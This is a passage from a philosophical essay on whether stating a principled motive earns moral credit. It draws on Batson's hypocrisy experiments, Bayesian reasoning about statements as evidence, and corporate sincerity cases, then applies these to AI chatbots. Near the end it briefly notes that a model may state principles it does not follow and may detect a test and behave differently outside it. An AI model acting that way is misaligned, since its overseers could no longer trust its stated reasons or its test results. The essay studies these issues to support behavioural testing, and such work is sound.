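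Paulina Sliwa, whose view Johnson King discusses, holds that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it because it is right and knows that it is right. Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, disputes the knowledge requirement. In his example, two people text a rabbi with a moral question. One gets an answer from the rabbi, and the other gets the same answer from a thief who stole the rabbi's phone and is right by chance. Only the first person gains knowledge, but Sinhababu thinks both deserve equal credit for acting on the answer. Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, finds the example unconvincing.

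These disagreements affect what a statement would have to report. If Arpaly is right, a shopkeeper who says "she needed the money" has named a better reason than one who says "my religion forbids cheating people of my own faith". If Johnson King is right, a shopkeeper must also have been trying to do the right thing to earn credit. All these accounts require him to have acted on the reason, but none requires him to state it.

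Johnson King notes that later dialogue suggests the soldier also, or perhaps only, acted because he needed a pilot for his own escape. She still interprets his act as principled, because he wanted to escape from a regime he thought evil. To defend giving him credit, she has to explain what moved him, because quoting his reply is not enough.

Someone who sincerely states a principled motive may be wrong about why they did a particular act and still deserve credit for caring about the principle. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), Johnson King says that people are praiseworthy for what they care about and what they try to do about it, and that they earn extra credit for right actions by putting the two into practice. On this view, a shopkeeper who really cares about honesty, but gives correct change today only to please his regulars, deserves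 some credit for caring but not the extra credit for today's honesty.

### A good argument from anyone

One reply to the argument is that observers can judge whether a stated reason justifies an action, whoever offers it. Voters can check the corrupt finance minister's claim that her tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, and they would be wrong to ignore it because she is corrupt.

A minister's argument for a tax can deserve a hearing without earning her moral credit. If an official who wanted the tax for the sake of children's health made the same argument, the case for the tax would be equally good, but that official would deserve different credit from the minister. Observers can therefore fully approve of the policy while withholding judgement on the minister.

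The reply also applies better to claims about the issue than to claims about the speaker. "The tax will reduce obesity" is a claim about the tax, which voters can test with health data. "I introduced it because I care about children" is a claim about the minister and adds nothing to the case for the tax. Similarly, a chatbot's explanation that a sales forecast is too optimistic is about the forecast, while its claim that it said so out of respect for honesty is about the chatbot.

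### Being held to one's words

Stating a principle can also change what the speaker does next. The political theorist Jon Elster called this the civilising force of hypocrisy. People who argue in public for what benefits them usually have to appeal to a more impartial principle, and they then find it awkward to drop that principle when it favours someone else. A principle that matches their interests too neatly also arouses suspicion, so they may choose one that concedes something to others. For example, a farmer who wants compensation for his flooded fields might argue that everyone who lost a crop deserves help. He will then have trouble opposing his neighbour's claim, even if he never cared about fairness.

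Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues, described in Sie's *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (2015), show both the effect and its limits. Participants privately divided two tasks between themselves and a stranger. One was easy and came with a chance to win $30, while the other was dull and unrewarded. In one version, 16 of 20 participants gave themselves the better task, although they rated the morality of this choice only 4.4 out of 9.

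The researchers then told other participants that people usually thought it fairest to give each person an equal chance, and offered them a coin. Half of them tossed it, and 90% of those who did ended up with the better task. A fair coin would have given it to about 50%, so roughly four in five of those who lost the toss must have taken it anyway. As a group, the people who tossed the coin rated their choice as more moral than those who did not (7.11 compared with 3.56), although the result was no fairer.

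When the researchers put a mirror on the wall, the outcomes matched what a fair coin would produce. A known principle could therefore constrain people, but only when something made them compare their behaviour with it. When the researchers used a mirror without first mentioning the equal-chance principle, four of 14 participants adopted a more convenient standard, saying that the most moral choice was to take the better task themselves.

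Elster's argument gives observers a reason to welcome and remember statements of principle, but it does not show that the speaker deserves credit when he makes one. If the farmer later supports his neighbour's claim, he may deserve credit then, depending on whether he acted out of fairness or fear of looking inconsistent.

An observer might still praise the farmer's speech in order to hold him to it. Arpaly distinguishes whether someone deserves praise from whether anyone ought to praise them, and praise can be useful without being deserved. But Johnson King warns that praise loses its power to motivate and inform when people give it regardless of merit. If the farmer gets the same praise for the speech as for supporting his neighbour, he has less reason to support him.

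### Principles people cannot put into words

Sie objects on the different ground that people can act morally without being able to state the principle. She compares morality to driving in traffic, where people learn much through practice and respond correctly without thinking about the rules. When asked to explain themselves, they often give whatever reason seems appropriate to the occasion. Arpaly describes a student who preaches selfishness while waving a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, but loses sleep helping other students.

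Sie also doubts that Batson's participants had broken a principle they really held. If two people kneel to help someone pick up dropped groceries and notice an expensive bracelet at the same moment, it seems natural to give each an equal chance of keeping it. But if one of them gets there first and sees it alone, few people would expect a coin toss. Batson's participants were alone and would never meet the stranger, so they were more like the person who got there first. The researchers' talk of fairness may have led participants to endorse a principle that does not apply to such cases in ordinary life.

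This objection is a good reason not to require a statement before giving credit, and also a reason not to treat every inaccurate statement as a sign of bad character. A shopkeeper who is honest because he could not bear to cheat anyone might say that he does it because it is good for business, since shopkeepers usually talk that way.

However, it does not justify giving people credit for the reasons they state. The student deserves credit for helping despite what he says, because concern for other students moved him. If people can act on principles they never state, and state principles that do not guide them, their statements are an even less reliable guide to what they deserve. Sie herself concludes that people should check whether the principles they state actually guide their conduct.

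### Statements as evidence

If credit depends on what moved the agent, observers can never be certain they have given the right amount. Kant accepted this, writing in the *Groundwork* that even the strictest self-examination never gets completely behind "the secret springs of action" (in the translation Saylor Academy reproduces). Observers who refused to give credit without proof would never give any, so they have to judge what probably moved the agent. The agent's stated reasons may help them judge, even if stating those reasons earns no credit.

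The value of a claim to act on principle as evidence depends on how much more often principled agents make it than others do. Suppose an observer thinks a shopkeeper is equally likely to be principled or not. Suppose 90% of principled shopkeepers say they act on principle, and 60% of the others say the same. Of 100 shopkeepers, 45 are principled and make the claim (90% of 50), and 30 are unprincipled and make it (60% of 50). A shopkeeper who makes the claim therefore has a 45 in 75, or 60%, chance of being principled.

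If 90% of both groups make the claim, 45 of the 90 who make it are principled, so the probability stays at 50%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the statement = odds before × (rate among principled agents ÷ rate among others)

The same rates also determine what an observer should conclude from silence. The table starts from even odds in each row.

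| Principled agents who state a principle | Others who state one | Probability of a principled motive after a statement | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 44% | 75% |

In the second row, stating a principle raises the probability by only 10 points, but staying silent lowers it by 30. An unprincipled shopkeeper who wants a good reputation therefore has a strong reason to state one. As more of them make the claim, the figures move towards the third row, where a statement provides no evidence. Principled shopkeepers can do little to prevent this, because nearly all of them already make it.

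This applies to any agent that gains from stating principles, such as a politician seeking votes, a job applicant, or a chatbot whose training rewards principled explanations. The reward most affects agents that would not otherwise have made the statement, and they are more likely to lack the motive they state. Statements may then not help observers tell principled agents from others, as with the two models that endorsed the same trading charter but followed it at very different rates.

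In the last row, a statement counts against the agent. This can happen if people with something to hide have more reason to advertise their principles, so a student who criticises a drinker unprompted can arouse suspicion. Rice Business warns that managers run the same risk if they launch a good cause without a plausible reason for getting involved, at a time when suspicion is already widespread.

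The shopkeeper deserves full credit if he acted on principle and none if he acted only for trade. An observer who sees a 60% probability that he acted on principle may hold a moderate opinion of him, but this doesn't mean he deserves 60% of the credit. The opinion reflects the observer's uncertainty about his motive, so new evidence can change it without changing what he deserves.

### What makes a statement more informative

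Requiring a larger sacrifice makes a statement better evidence only if it deters unprincipled agents more than principled ones. Suppose that a reputation for principle brings a shopkeeper $500 in extra business. A shopkeeper who cares only about money will donate $100 if that convinces customers, because he still makes $400. If it takes $600 to convince them, he will keep quiet, while one who cares about the cause may still give. The larger donation also excludes principled shopkeepers who cannot afford it, so silence becomes weaker evidence that a shopkeeper is unprincipled.

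Consumers seem to make a similar comparison between what a company gives and what it gains. *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations* reports three experiments in which perceived sincerity depended partly on how much a company contributed to a cause relative to what it spent advertising the contribution. Good works improved the company's image when its motives seemed sincere and damaged it when they seemed insincere. These experiments measured what consumers believed, and a company that knows this ratio affects perceived sincerity can adjust it to improve its image.

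Observers learn most about an agent's motive when the principle and the reward favour different actions. A shopkeeper who gives correct change in front of a queue of regulars reveals little, because honesty also protects his business. Suppose instead that a tourist leaves $20 on the counter when no one is watching, and that 80% of principled shopkeepers would run after her to return it, compared with 10% of the others. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the shopkeeper is principled, learning that he returned the money raises that to 89%, while learning that he kept it lowers it to 18%. A stated principle helps the observer by identifying which cases to look for.

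Someone who stops acting on a principle when it becomes difficult may still care about it. Arpaly suggests that the more someone cares about something, the more it takes to stop them from acting for its sake. She describes a donor who gives when life is going well but not when she is depressed, and another who gives on a whim because her credit card is within reach of the bed. Both act for moral reasons, but their concern is weaker than that of someone who keeps giving through a severe depression. So observers should ask how difficult it had become to act on the principle when the agent gave up.

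In another of Batson's experiments, participants could let the experimenter toss the coin, so they could not cheat. Of those who decided to use a coin, 80% chose this option. The figure fell to 25% when mistakes on the worse task would lead to electric shocks, and half the participants simply gave themselves the better task. Batson and his co-author Thompson thought that people who set morality aside whenever following it would hurt them have no real principles. Sie prefers another of Batson's descriptions, "overpowered integrity", in which people intend to be fair but then give in. Arpaly's account supports Sie, since people who give in to the threat of shocks may still have cared about being fair.

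Consistency across cases is further evidence that an agent is principled. Suppose that principled agents keep to a principle in 80% of difficult cases and others do so in 40%. If the odds that an agent is principled start out even, keeping to the principle once raises them to 2 to 1, or 67%. Keeping to it three times raises them to 8 to 1, or 89%, provided that the cases are independent. If the shopkeeper knew that the same inspector was watching all three times, the three cases may be little better evidence than one. Repeating his stated reason adds even less, because whatever led him to give it the first time will probably lead him to give it again.

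### Companies and sincerity

People argue about whether a company means what it says, even though they disagree about whether companies have motives at all. In *Corporate Sincerity*, Rozeboom (2025) defines a company as sincere if it says or does something meant to express certain values, and those values actually guide the statement or action through their role in the company's decisions. Rozeboom holds that a company has to be sincere in this sense to deserve moral credit for a public act of principle.

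The second condition rules out a company that holds a value but mentions it only for profit. Suppose a retailer generally protects its customers' privacy, but its marketing department launches a privacy campaign solely to increase sales. The retailer's claim about its values is true, but those values are not why it launched the campaign.

In Rozeboom's examples, observers look for evidence outside the statement. Hobby Lobby, an American craft-shop chain, cited religious principles when it sought an exemption from paying for certain contraceptives for its employees. Critics pointed out that it had spent nearly a decade smuggling historical artefacts from Iraq, although its principles forbid theft, while supporters pointed to its donations to religious charities and its closing on Sundays.

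Closing on Sundays is fairly strong evidence of religious commitment, because it presumably costs the company sales and has nothing to do with the exemption. The smuggling counts against a general claim to live by religious principles. It is weaker evidence about the company's objection to contraception, since a company may take one religious rule seriously and break another.

People dispute whether Starbucks deserves credit for supporting LGBTQ rights. The company lobbied the US Senate to protect same-sex marriage, but it also sold expensive drinks for Pride Month, and critics accused it of neglecting the needs of its part-time LGBTQ employees. The drinks are weak evidence of its motives because selling them serves both its stated values and its profits. Its treatment of those employees is a better test if meeting their needs would cost money and attract no publicity.

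Courts can use similar evidence without claiming to know what someone actually thinks. *Questioning Sincerity*, a *Stanford Law Review* article on religious exemptions after the Hobby Lobby case, argues that judges are well equipped to detect fraudulent claims of belief using objective criteria. It cites Justice Alito's view that a company's claim would fail if the company only pretended to hold a religious belief to gain an exemption for financial reasons.

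### Motives without feelings

In earlier work on corporate credit, Rozeboom addresses a more basic objection, that a company cannot have good motives because it has no feelings or consciousness. Arpaly and Markovits propose that agents deserve credit for responding to moral reasons, but Rozeboom argues that deserving credit takes more than this. He imagines two people who help someone for the same reason, to relieve that person's need. Charity enjoys helping the way others enjoy baking or football, but does not particularly care about the people she helps. Carey cares about the person in front of her, and Rozeboom thinks she deserves much more credit because of this concern.

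This seems to exclude companies, since caring normally involves feelings. Rozeboom replies that what matters is how an attitude shapes decisions. He breaks respect for a person into four functions:

- treating the person's decision as a reason not to interfere
- setting aside a range of reasons in favour of interfering
- keeping track of how the person's authority over their own affairs bears on what one is considering
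- giving the person a say before deciding matters that are theirs to decide

Rozeboom argues that a company could build these functions into its procedures without feeling anything. In his view, feelings matter to observers mainly as a sign that someone's decisions show this kind of concern. He thinks a company can deserve credit even if it also cares about profit, but he does not say how many real companies qualify.

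Not everyone will accept that feelings are only a sign. A friend who visits you in hospital because she is worried about you may seem to deserve more gratitude than one who follows the same routine without feeling anything. Rozeboom's description of care is also more demanding than his description of respect. It includes understanding what a situation is like for another person, which is hard to attribute to a procedure.

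### What carries over to AI models

Much of this method works for AI models whether or not they have motives. If a chatbot says that it respects users' decisions, researchers can test for the functions on Rozeboom's list. For example, if a user decides to keep a blunt paragraph in a letter against the chatbot's advice, researchers could check whether the chatbot leaves the paragraph alone, even when rewriting it would earn a higher score. They could repeat the case thousands of times and change one detail at a time, which nobody can do with a company. But a model may detect a test and behave differently outside it.

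The reasoning about evidence also applies to chatbots. Observers learn less from principled language when it is rewarded, whether the speaker is a chatbot or a shopkeeper, and more from cases in which principle and reward diverge. They can also judge a chatbot's argument on its merits, as they can the corrupt minister's. These points concern how a model is likely to behave and whether its answers are sound.

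Moral credit, by contrast, requires a motive to reward. Rozeboom writes for readers who already accept that companies can be morally responsible, and extends the idea from blame to credit. Anyone who applies his argument to AI models has to defend separately the claim that models can be morally responsible. Companies also consist of people whose understanding and concern can shape the company's decisions, while a model has no such members.

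If having a motive depends only on how considerations shape decisions, a model that consistently passed these tests might have one. It might still resemble Charity more than Carey if training had given it a general tendency to help without concern for the particular user. If motives require feelings or consciousness, passing would show only that the model behaves as if it had a motive.

Whether or not a chatbot has motives, it does not earn moral credit merely by saying that it acted on principle. If it has no motives, it has nothing to be credited for, although its developers may deserve some credit for making it behave well. If it has motives, the credit depends on which ones produced the answer.

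People can often decide whether to use a chatbot without deciding whether its stated reasons deserve moral credit. Rozeboom distinguishes relying on a computer to work properly from trusting a company to show goodwill. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a contract needs it to find the unfair clauses, including any that its developer would prefer to keep. A record of finding such clauses is better evidence that it will do so than a statement that it cares about fairness. The question does matter for gratitude, which is a response to goodwill, because a program without goodwill could have the same record.
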